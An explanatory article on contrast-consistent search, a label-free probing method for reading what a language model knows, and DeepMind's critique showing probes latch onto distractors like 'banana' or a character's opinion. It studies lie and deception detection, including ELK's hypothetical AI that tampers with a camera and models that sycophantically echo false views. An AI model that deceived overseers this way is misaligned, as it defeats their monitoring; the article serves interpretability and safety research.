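# Google DeepMind's critique of unsupervised knowledge discovery in language models

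## What is contrast-consistent search, and why was it expected to find what a model knows?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a language model's internal activations, rather than its answers, to work out which statements the model treats as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and it drew attention because it didn't need people to label statements as true or false. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), five researchers at Google DeepMind and one at Google Research, argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS and similar methods find whatever feature of the text stands out most inside the model, rather than knowledge.

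### Outputs, knowledge and labels

Language models are trained to predict text, whether or not it is true, so a model that imitates human writing will reproduce common misconceptions. A chatbot tuned for engagement may become compelling at the expense of accuracy, and one trained on human ratings may learn errors that look right to the raters. But keeping track of what is true helps with many prediction tasks, so a model may well encode the right answer even when it outputs a wrong one. A model's latent knowledge is the information it encodes and uses, whether or not its output states it. Burns and colleagues attributed these errors to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they doubted that larger models alone would fix them.

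One obvious remedy is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it reads a text). Researchers can label thousands of statements as true or false and train the probe to predict the labels. This requires correct labels, which people can't supply in the cases that matter most, where they don't know the answer. A subtler problem is that the labels should record what the model knows, which people easily confuse with what they know themselves and with what they think the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues raised this problem in a post that accompanied their paper.

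*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, set out the general problem a year before CCS. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks the plan whose footage looks best to people. Some plans tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine while the diamond is gone. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict the footage so well. Suppose the engineers then train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using scenes simple enough for humans to label. Two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They give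 identical answers on all the training scenes but different answers when the footage fools people. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better.

CCS attempted to solve a practical version of this problem on existing models. Because it uses no labels, it can't arrive at the human simulator by copying human judgements from them. But it could still arrive there another way, because a model trained on human text may itself represent what people believe.

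### How the method works

CCS turns a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and the appended answer is the label word. Only one text is correct, and CCS is not told which. The researchers build a pair for every question in a dataset, run each text through the model and record one layer's activations at the last token (the last word or word fragment the model reads). These activations are $\phi(x_i^+)$ for the "Yes" text of question $i$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ for the "No" text.

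The two sets of activations differ for at least two reasons: one text in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues want to detect only the second difference. To remove the effect of the label word, they normalise the activations by subtracting the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and doing the same separately for the "No" texts.

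$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Now both groups have the same centre, and the hope is that the label word no longer separates them. (In practice the researchers also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

The probe itself is about as simple as a classifier can be. It takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations, adds a constant and passes the result through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

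$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

The output is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model alone. What it minimises is the CCS loss, the average over all contrast pairs of two terms:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

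The consistency term comes from the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. By itself it is useless, because a probe can satisfy it by giving 0.5 to every text. The confidence term penalises that by pushing the smaller of the two outputs towards zero. It too fails by itself, since a probe could then give nearly zero to everything. Some worked cases:

| Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
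|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The third and fourth rows show a side effect that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A probe always scores better with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 than with 0.6 and 0.4, however unsure the underlying model may be. At best, therefore, CCS recovers which of two answers a model favours, but not how strongly.

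Training can end in different places depending on the random starting point, or seed, so Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question they averaged the two outputs, after turning the second one round:

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]$$

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85, so the question falls in the group above 0.5.

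The loss does not determine which side means "true". The last two rows of the table have the same loss, though one is the other with its answers reversed, so training cannot distinguish a probe that gets every question right from one that gets every question wrong. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. They also sketched a way to choose without labels, but did not use it in their tests. If two statements fall on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and the side on which it lands is the false side. Keeping the better reading takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means that no CCS probe can score below 50%, and it raises the score that luck alone can produce.

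Burns and colleagues expected contrast-consistent search to find a model's knowledge because they thought truth has consistency properties that few other features inside a language model are likely to share. If they were right, few features could produce a probe that is both confident and consistent, so a search for such a probe would plausibly find what the model knows. Because the method uses no human answers, it might then also work on questions that no human can answer.

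### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5, GPT-J and the question-answering model UnifiedQA, on ten datasets ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They compared CCS with the models' own answers to prompts without worked examples ("zero-shot"), after shifting the threshold so that each model chose each of the two answers half the time ("calibrated"). CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression, a probe trained with the correct labels and meant as a ceiling. These averages exclude the model T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

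CCS's average lead of four points was modest and uneven. On T5 it gained almost 13 points, which accounts for well over half of the average lead across the five models, while on RoBERTa it did about two points worse than the model's own answers. It scored 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the six models built, like today's chatbots, to predict the next word from left to right. A simpler label-free method in the same paper came within about a point of CCS on average. Still, probes trained on one dataset often worked on others with different label words. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, which is hard to explain if each probe had merely learned a quirk of its own dataset.

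"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" was mainly concerned with cases where a model's output is wrong. To create such cases, the researchers put a string of absurd answers before each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping that the models would go on to give false answers. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the most striking evidence that CCS could recover something the output had lost, but the paper also gave reasons for caution. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the prefix. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have been confused by the strange format rather than the falsehoods. CCS was also robust only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the text. With activations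 from the decoder, the part that writes the answer, its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Vikrant Varma, who co-wrote the DeepMind critique, told Daniel Filan in a 2024 podcast interview that CCS would have to beat zero-shot accuracy by quite a large margin before anyone could be confident that it finds the truth when a model's outputs are misleading. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, which they listed as a limitation. They also noted that CCS needs a model that can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while reading it.

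### Doubts in 2023

In March 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets that each model could clearly solve. He first tested untrained probes with random weights. Scored by the same better-of-two rule, they averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, so 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS. Burns agreed in a reply, but added that going from 75% to 95% still removes four out of five errors.

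Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be orthogonal to (at right angles to) all the earlier ones. After twenty rounds accuracy had dropped only slightly, so the probe CCS first found was one of many that do about equally well. This doesn't show that models contain twenty or more different truth-like features, because a single feature could produce the same result. Suppose every true statement sits at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate alone then sorts them perfectly, and all the coordinates are orthogonal, but there is still only one feature. Consistent with this, when Roger deleted the single direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one, both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally one truth-like feature. Both men agreed that nobody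 yet knew whether it amounts to what the model believes.

The trained probes were also less consistent than the theory behind them suggests. On new questions their loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss a probe would get by ignoring the text and always answering 0.4. Many gave high scores to both members of a pair, or low scores to both, and were right on average only because they tended to score the correct one higher. Burns replied that accuracy mattered more to him than loss. That is reasonable if the goal is a good classifier, but it weakens the argument that probes find the truth by being consistent.

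Levinstein and Herrmann, whose paper followed in June, found a clearer failure. They used LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and built contrast pairs from simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The CCS loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they reported, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. They could see why at two of the three layers. At one of these, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.990 and sentences with one 0.012, although about half of each group was true. It had learned to detect negation, which normalisation should have hidden. Their reported probes had an extra hidden layer, which can exploit differences that remain when two groups have the same average, so the result is weaker evidence against the linear probes of the original paper. Levinstein and Herrmann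 did say that other set-ups gave similar outcomes.

They also argued that better normalisation would not fix the approach, because coherence cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For any property $P$, the probability that a sentence is true and has $P$, plus the probability that it is false or lacks $P$, equals one. "True and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as "true". This argument does not carry over directly to CCS, which compares a sentence with its negation. For a true but little-known fact, neither the sentence nor its negation is "true and commonly believed", which the consistency term would penalise. Their other example, "believed by most people", avoids this problem wherever most people believe either the sentence or its negation, and it is very nearly the human simulator of 2021.

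Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind say they spent a lot of time trying to make CCS work well enough to build a deception detector, which would compare the knowledge elicited from a model with the model's claims and flag any mismatch. They especially liked that CCS required no labels for what the model knows. Good accuracy on film reviews is not enough for such a detector, because the probe could still be tracking the wrong thing. If it tracks the opinion of a person mentioned in the text, and the model sycophantically repeats that person's false opinion, the probe will match the claim and the detector will classify the claim as honest.

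## Does a low CCS loss show that a probe has found knowledge?

Farquhar and colleagues began their case against CCS with two short theorems. For any way of sorting the questions into two groups, however arbitrary, some probe sorts them that way and has a loss as low as a probe for the truth. A low loss by itself is therefore no evidence of knowledge. But the theorems show only that such probes exist, not how training could arrive at one. That became clear in a separate dispute, which also revealed something odd inside language models.

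### Any labelling can reach zero loss

Theorem 1 applies to any rule $h$ that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each yes-or-no question $q_i$ in a set. The rule could give the correct answer, or it could record whether the question starts with the letter "I". A probe that outputs $h(q_i)$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h(q_i)$ for the "No" text has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and CCS combines its two outputs into the answer $h(q_i)$.

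To prove this, one puts the two outputs into the loss:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. The combined answer is

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q_i) + (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big] = h(q_i)$$

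Here is the letter rule on four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Starts with "I" ($h$) | Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is ice frozen water? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Do spiders have ten legs? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

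The probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than chance, yet it has the same loss as a probe that gets all four right. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe's loss can only come close to zero. The rule is absurd, but a similar one could arise by accident. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose questions all happen to begin with "What" or "Why", a pattern that the researchers might never notice.

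In his interview with Varma, Filan interpreted the theorem to mean that a probe could achieve an equally good loss by treating the answers to one question as answers to another. For example, given "Are cats mammals?", the probe could classify "Yes" and "No" as if the question were "Is Tony Abbott the current prime minister of Australia?" Varma agreed with this interpretation.

### Flipping answers leaves the loss unchanged

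Real probes don't reach zero loss, but Theorem 2 shows that even then the loss function itself doesn't favour a probe for the truth over the others. For any probe $p$ and any labelling $g$, there is a probe that answers every question as $g$ does and has exactly the same loss as $p$. It keeps $p$'s outputs on the questions where $p$'s answer agrees with $g$, and replaces each output with one minus that output on the rest.

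The paper writes this with a version of exclusive or (XOR), the combination of two yes-or-no features that is true when exactly one of them is true. To extend it to numbers between 0 and 1, the authors define

$$a \oplus b = (1 - a)\,b + (1 - b)\,a$$

If $b$ is 0 this gives back $a$, and if $b$ is 1 it gives $1 - a$. With $f_p(q_i)$ for the old probe's yes-or-no answer, the new probe is

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \big[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\big]$$

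The square bracket is 1 where the old probe and $g$ disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the flip applies only where they disagree. A flip changes the sign of $p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))$, the quantity inside the consistency term, but squaring removes this change. The flip also reverses the combined answer, from $\tilde{p}(q_i)$ to $1 - \tilde{p}(q_i)$.

The confidence term needs a repair before the proof goes through. As Burns and colleagues wrote it, it looks only for an output near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. The DeepMind authors replaced it with a symmetric version:

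$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-),\; 1 - p(x_i^+),\; 1 - p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

A flip only reorders these four numbers, so their minimum stays the same. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 show the difference:

| | Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Combined answer | Consistency | Original confidence | Symmetric confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 (Yes) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
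| After the flip | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 (No) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Farquhar and colleagues change the loss before proving a theorem about it, but the change makes little difference here. Under the original loss, the flip lowers the total from 0.05 to 0.02, regardless of whether "Yes" or "No" is correct. Whether the flip raises or lowers the loss depends only on whether the two outputs add up to more or less than one. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a downward bias that nobody had a reason to want. Because of this bias, a probe that must give every text the same number does best at 0.4 under the original loss, while 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good under the symmetric one. Theorem 1 holds for both versions.

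Burns and colleagues needed one bit of information to decide which of a probe's two classes means "true". Theorem 2 shows that the same ambiguity exists for every question separately, so a thousand questions have $2^{1000}$ labellings with equal loss. Identifying the correct one would take one bit per question, equivalent to the full set of labels that CCS was supposed to do without.

### From the loss to what training finds

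Neither theorem shows that CCS will learn a silly labelling. A CCS probe is only a weighted sum. With more weights than training texts, it could fit almost any labelling of those texts, but it can apply the same rule to new questions only if the model already represents a matching feature along some direction. Even if such a direction exists, training has to find it. Farquhar and colleagues make both points, and they think the outcome depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training set-up to reach one solution rather than another that fits equally well. These biases can change with the prompt, the optimiser or the model.

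Burns and colleagues claimed that few of the features inside a language model would satisfy the loss, not that only truth could. Theorems about arbitrary labellings can't refute that claim, but they do show that the loss itself gives no reason to expect knowledge. If CCS works, it works because of facts about models and training, which somebody then has to establish. Farquhar and colleagues add that the method's defenders should bear the burden of proof, since nobody had shown why linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things.

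Filan offered a defence of CCS. A sentence is mostly its content, so a model that reads "cats are mammals" probably represents that proposition. Tracking whether the proposition is true would also help the model predict later text, because a speaker who is wrong about cats is more likely to say other false things. Truth might then be the strongest feature, so CCS would find it.

Varma agreed that this could well hold for simple statements, if models have beliefs about the truth at all. But a model trained on the internet also represents many kinds of people. Suppose a text contains a claim that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not, followed by a false claim that Republicans believe. To predict what comes next, the model may rely more on what Republicans believe than on what is true. A Republican who believes a claim also rejects its negation, so this feature is as consistent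 as the truth, and the loss can't distinguish them. Varma's thought experiment shows that Filan's argument can fail, but not how often.

### How a probe could detect "banana"

In one of the DeepMind experiments, half the texts end in "banana" and half in "shed", and many of the CCS probes sorted the questions by that word instead of by the right answer. Sam Marks, a researcher who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, commented under the post by Farquhar and colleagues that this result seemed impossible. Both members of a contrast pair end in the same extra word, so a probe that detects "banana" outputs 1 and 1 for some pairs and 0 and 0 for the rest. The consistency term is then 1, its worst possible value, for every pair.

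Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe detects something else: the XOR of the extra word and the label word. For film reviews, where the label words are "positive" and "negative", the two candidates look like this:

| Extra word | Label word | Output of a "banana" detector | Output of the XOR probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | positive | 1 | 1 |
| banana | negative | 1 | 0 |
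| shed | positive | 0 | 0 |
| shed | negative | 0 | 1 |

The XOR probe gives opposite outputs within each pair, so its loss is zero. Combining the two outputs gives 1 for every "banana" question and 0 for every "shed" question. This is the probe from Theorem 1, with the extra word as the labelling $h$.

Normalisation was meant to stop a probe from using the label word, but it doesn't remove the XOR. It subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The label word is constant within the "positive" texts and within the "negative" texts, so the subtraction removes it. The XOR is 1 for half the texts in each group and 0 for the other half, so the two halves still differ after its average of 0.5 is subtracted.

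Shah pointed out that further normalisation to remove the XOR would risk breaking CCS where it works as intended, because the truth feature that CCS is meant to find has the same form. If "banana" in the table is replaced with a positive review and "shed" with a negative one, the last column shows whether the text is true.

With the label word gone, the XOR for the truth has no advantage over the XOR for the extra word, and the probe finds whichever separates the activations more cleanly. Filan asked Varma whether the probes with the lowest loss tended to be the ones that found the truth. Varma thought the opposite, that the lower-loss probes had followed "banana" and "shed". If so, Burns and colleagues' rule of keeping the lowest-loss probe would tend to select the wrong probes here.

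### Marks's experiment

Shah's answer requires the language model to have computed more than the two words themselves. If a model stored only the extra word and the label word, each along its own direction, the four combinations would sit at the corners of a square. The XOR groups opposite corners together, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The model must have computed something that separates the two pairs along another direction for a linear probe to succeed.

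Shah suggested that models do this because it is useful. With $a$, $b$ and their XOR all available, a later layer can compute any yes-or-no function of the two as a weighted sum plus a constant. For instance, "both $a$ and $b$" is $(a + b - a \oplus b)/2$. He presented this explanation as a guess. He also said that the team had seen the XOR in plots left out of the paper. Marks thought it would be shocking if models generally did this, and in January 2024 he set out to show that they don't.

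Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, with 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their 1,500 negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks took the layer 14 activations at the final full stop and trained supervised probes on 80% of the statements. The most telling target was the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains *not*", because it is of no apparent use to a model. The probes predicted it almost perfectly. They could still predict it after Marks had subtracted the averages of the negated and the plain statements separately, as CCS does with its label words. Random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" gave the same result, and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

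A further test suggested that models learn to represent XORs in a way that probes can read. Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the general statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled copy, but did no better than 75% on their XOR. A probe can reach 75% without detecting the XOR, by detecting "Alice or *not*" instead, which agrees with the XOR in three cases out of four.

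The finding may not be universal. A commenter who tried something similar on a different model, with product reviews in place of cities, could read the name and the sentiment of the review with over 90% accuracy, but got no more than 75% on the XOR of the two. The attempt was quick, and the commenter had low confidence in the result. Shah had never claimed that models represent the XOR of every two features.

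### Why XORs are a problem for other probes

Marks's concern extended well beyond CCS. Suppose someone uses labels to train a probe to detect $a$, on texts in which $b$ happens to be always false. On those texts $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical, so if both are equally strong in the activations, the probe learns an even mixture of the two. On new texts where $b$ is true, $a \oplus b$ is the opposite of $a$, so the two halves of the mixture cancel and the probe does no better than chance.

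Researchers already take care that the feature they want doesn't correlate with another feature in their training data. But here $b$ never varies in training, so there is no correlation to find. $b$ might be as ordinary as "this text is about geography". To be safe, the training data would have to vary in every feature the model represents. XORs also greatly increase the number of possible features. Twenty basic features have 190 XORs of two, but just over a million combinations if an XOR can include any number of them.

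In practice, probes often do carry over to new data. Marks's truth probe, trained on the "Alice" statements, worked on the "Bob" statements, although one trained on plain statements did much less well on negated ones. Probes most likely carry over because basic features are stronger than their XORs. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variance, and their XOR showed up only from the sixth onwards. Shah noted that a moderate difference in strength might be enough. If $a$ is either −2 or 2 and the XOR is either −1 or 1, a probe that weights them 2 to 1 gives scores of ±5 in training. On the new texts the XOR has the opposite sign to $a$, so the scores shrink to ±3, but every answer is still right.

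CCS lacks this protection because its normalisation removes a basic feature, the label word, and leaves the probe to fit one of the weaker XORs. Shah expected that without normalisation, the probes in nearly all of the DeepMind experiments would have found the label word.

### Where the XORs come from

It remained unclear why a model would make "Alice XOR *not*" readable. Marks leaned towards thinking it is a by-product. A model computes many useful features, some of which happen to depend slightly on combinations of the two, and a probe can add up these small effects. But Marks found it surprising that this would give near-perfect accuracy. Varma told Filan that it is less confusing to think of entanglement, where the model reads an odd word and a label and starts a computation that depends on both, which subtracting an average can't undo. Filan asked whether a network with random weights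 would then show the effect too. Varma found this plausible but hadn't checked, and Marks's shuffled model is evidence against it.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied networks that represent more features than they have neurons. They proved that a single layer with random weights makes "both $a$ and $b$" linearly readable for every pair of features, if the layer is wide enough and only a few features are active at once. The XOR is then linearly readable too, since $a \oplus b$ equals $a + b$ minus twice "both". They suggest that this could explain Marks's result, and warn that a probe may find concepts that the model never uses. The XOR was missing in the shuffled LLaMA, which fits badly with the proof but doesn't strictly contradict it, because the proof concerns very wide layers and probes that read the neurons directly.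 Fabien Roger, who had earlier raised doubts about CCS, ran a quick simulation in which the XOR was readable after ten random layers only if the input contained many copies of each feature, as may often be the case in language models.

A small trained network suggests why ordinary probes still work even when other features can be read from the same neurons. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute whether both inputs were active for every pair of 100 inputs, with three active at a time. A probe can also read the XOR of two inputs from the same neurons, but it needs larger weights. Across the four relevant groups of neurons, the largest weight is about 13 for the XOR and 4 for a single input. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, so training tends to favour the single input, though Newgas notes that this preference can reverse under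 some settings. Nobody has shown that this explanation holds in a full language model.

If XORs are mostly by-products, it would help to distinguish them from features that a model relies on. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that people often conflate, that a model embeds a feature linearly in its activations and that a linear probe can decode it. Marks's experiments show only that a linear probe can decode XORs. The theory of computation in superposition suggests a possible test. It predicts that a model must correct small errors along the directions of its real features more than along arbitrary ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report signs of such correction in language models. If XOR directions lack it,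 researchers could use its absence to rule out probes that follow them. This still wouldn't separate what a model knows from what it expects a Republican to believe, since a model may well rely on both.

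## What did the probes learn in DeepMind's experiments?

The theorems don't show what CCS finds in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran five experiments. In three, they put a known distractor, a feature unrelated to the right answer, into the prompts and checked whether the probes picked it up. The other two tested how much the wording of a prompt matters and whether CCS differs from a simpler method. Label-free probes often followed the distractor, but it is much less clear that they followed the beliefs of a character the model was simulating.

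### Models, prompts and scoring

The team used three language models: DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B (one of the models in the original CCS paper) and T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. All three date from 2019 to 2022 and are far weaker than current models.

Each of the first four experiments compares a default prompt, similar to those of Burns and colleagues, with modified prompts that differ only in their text. The researchers trained CCS probes on each prompt and also applied two other label-free methods. The PCA method takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions at zero. K-means sorts the same differences into two clusters. A probe with random weights was the floor, and logistic regression with the correct labels was the ceiling. The researchers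 ran every method with 50 seeds and reported all 50. They scored logistic regression on its own training texts, where a probe with many weights can do well by memorising, which makes the ceiling less informative.

### Banana and shed

The first experiment used film reviews. The default prompt gave a review, followed by a sentence stating that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt added a word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Each probe was scored separately on the sentiment and the extra word. Because the words were assigned at random, a probe that always got one right would get the other right only about half the time.

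On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods identified the sentiment well with the default prompt. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, which is chance. The PCA method and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead. The CCS probes were divided: many detected the word with 100% accuracy, and others did not, although they differed only in their random starting weights. (A probe can do this without breaking the consistency rule because Chinchilla represents the XOR of the extra word and the label word.)

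Filan noticed that many of the CCS probes seemed to follow neither the sentiment nor the extra word, and asked Varma what they had found instead. Varma didn't know. The team had looked at how such probes sorted the examples and couldn't make sense of the groups. So the paper's summary, that these methods find the most prominent feature, fits CCS less well than the other two methods, and is true of the PCA method almost by definition.

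Plots of the activations showed that Chinchilla still represented the reviews' sentiment, though the points separated more clearly by extra word. Varma thought that an odd word would disrupt a fairly weak model like Chinchilla, and expected it to affect instruction-tuned models less. It did affect T5-FLAN-XXL less. Label-free methods could still recover the right answers from that model, though some CCS probes learned the extra word.

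Results on other datasets were more mixed. Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but accuracy was not high even with the default prompt. Results were noisy on DBpedia, where the task is to choose which of two topics fits a text. The right answer was the most prominent feature there, followed by the extra word, so the PCA method and k-means did well, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. On T5-11B, the pattern held for reviews and BoolQ with lower accuracy, but every label-free method was near chance on DBpedia.

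### Alice's stated opinion

Examples in real datasets don't end in "banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distractor. In the modified prompt, Alice is an expert on film reviews, and everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. The review is followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Next comes the question "What do you think?", and the text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

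On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods now predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review, and the CCS probes were no longer divided. The problem appeared at every layer the team tested. Mentioning Alice's view once was enough to cause it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. One mention had too little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the researchers repeated her view in several sentences, such as "She says it's clearly positive". With five mentions, most probes predicted Alice's opinion, although the CCS probes were again divided.

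The probes may have detected only whether the two instances of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that this much simpler feature would explain the result equally well. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the words match in the "positive" text and differ in the "negative" one. A probe that detects a match therefore gives opposite outputs within each pair, and its answer is always the same as Alice's opinion, without needing to represent Alice.

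In the interview with Filan, Varma also raised the possibility that the probe is only detecting which word the model is about to predict, since the prompt encourages the model to continue the text as Alice would. That would still be a failure, because CCS was meant to recover the truth when a model's outputs are misleading.

The prompt itself is also open to objection, because it ends with a claim about what the speaker thinks, after a statement that everyone copies Alice. If Alice said "positive", then "I think it is positive" is plausibly true, whatever the review is like. A probe that tracked the truth of the whole text might therefore match Alice's opinion too. The banana experiment doesn't have this problem, because its final claim is about the review.

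### Alice the anti-capitalist

In the third experiment, the task is again to choose the topic of a text, but Alice's opinion of the final text is not given and has to be inferred. The prompt begins with three worked examples. In the default version, Alice answers them all correctly. In the modified version, she correctly classifies an album, but classifies the audio company Phase as an animal and a drinks company as an album. This version also describes her as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Half of the prompts end with a text about a company.

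The researchers used only the texts that weren't about companies to decide which side of each probe means "true". A probe that follows Alice's opinion should therefore score high on those texts and close to zero on texts about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes did this, while the rest mostly gave the right topic. The other two label-free methods, PCA and k-means, stayed accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the activations formed four clusters, which a method could have split by Alice's opinion instead of by topic. That is a risk, but neither PCA nor k-means split them that way.

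The results on the other models gave even less support. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high with both prompts. The team suspected that repeating Alice's view would change this, but did not test it. On T5-11B, with both prompts, CCS scored much better on companies than on other topics, where it scored about 60%, so it had probably learned little more than whether a text was about a company. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the effect on the smaller Mistral-7B.

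The wording is a problem here as well, because the last line, 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"', is a statement about what Alice says rather than about the topic. When the text is about a company, the true version is the one in which Alice gives the wrong topic. The probes that Farquhar and colleagues count as misled may therefore have judged the text correctly.

A more direct search for other people's beliefs failed. In the post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped to show that CCS would find probes that tracked those beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They suggest that Chinchilla may have been too weak to detect the pattern, the code may have had a bug, or there may have been no robust direction to find. The probes also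 failed to generalize from the training set to the texts the team used to interpret them. Most of the team still put the chance that their hypothesis was right at 90% to 95%, while one member lowered their estimate to 75% after the experiment. This was the closest they came to testing Varma's example of a model that represents what Republicans believe, which remains a thought experiment.

### Would the best seed have avoided the distractor?

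The method of Burns and colleagues keeps only the lowest-loss probe out of ten, so it would discard most of the 50 probes in DeepMind's plots, and its result depends on which probes have the lowest loss. This makes no difference in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, where the probes on Chinchilla agreed. But where about half the probes follow Alice the anti-capitalist, a batch of ten will almost certainly include some that follow her and some that don't, so the method could give either result.

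Varma recalled, prefaced with "I think", that the lowest-loss probes for "banana" and "shed" followed the distractor. This fits the plots, where the extra word separates the points more cleanly than the sentiment does, but the paper does not report which probes had the lowest loss. Nobody has reported whether the lowest-loss probes followed the distractor for the anti-capitalist prompt, where the answer would matter most. The objection is weaker against the PCA method and k-means, which varied little between seeds and still followed both the extra word and Alice's stated opinion.

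### Is an instruction to be literal irrelevant?

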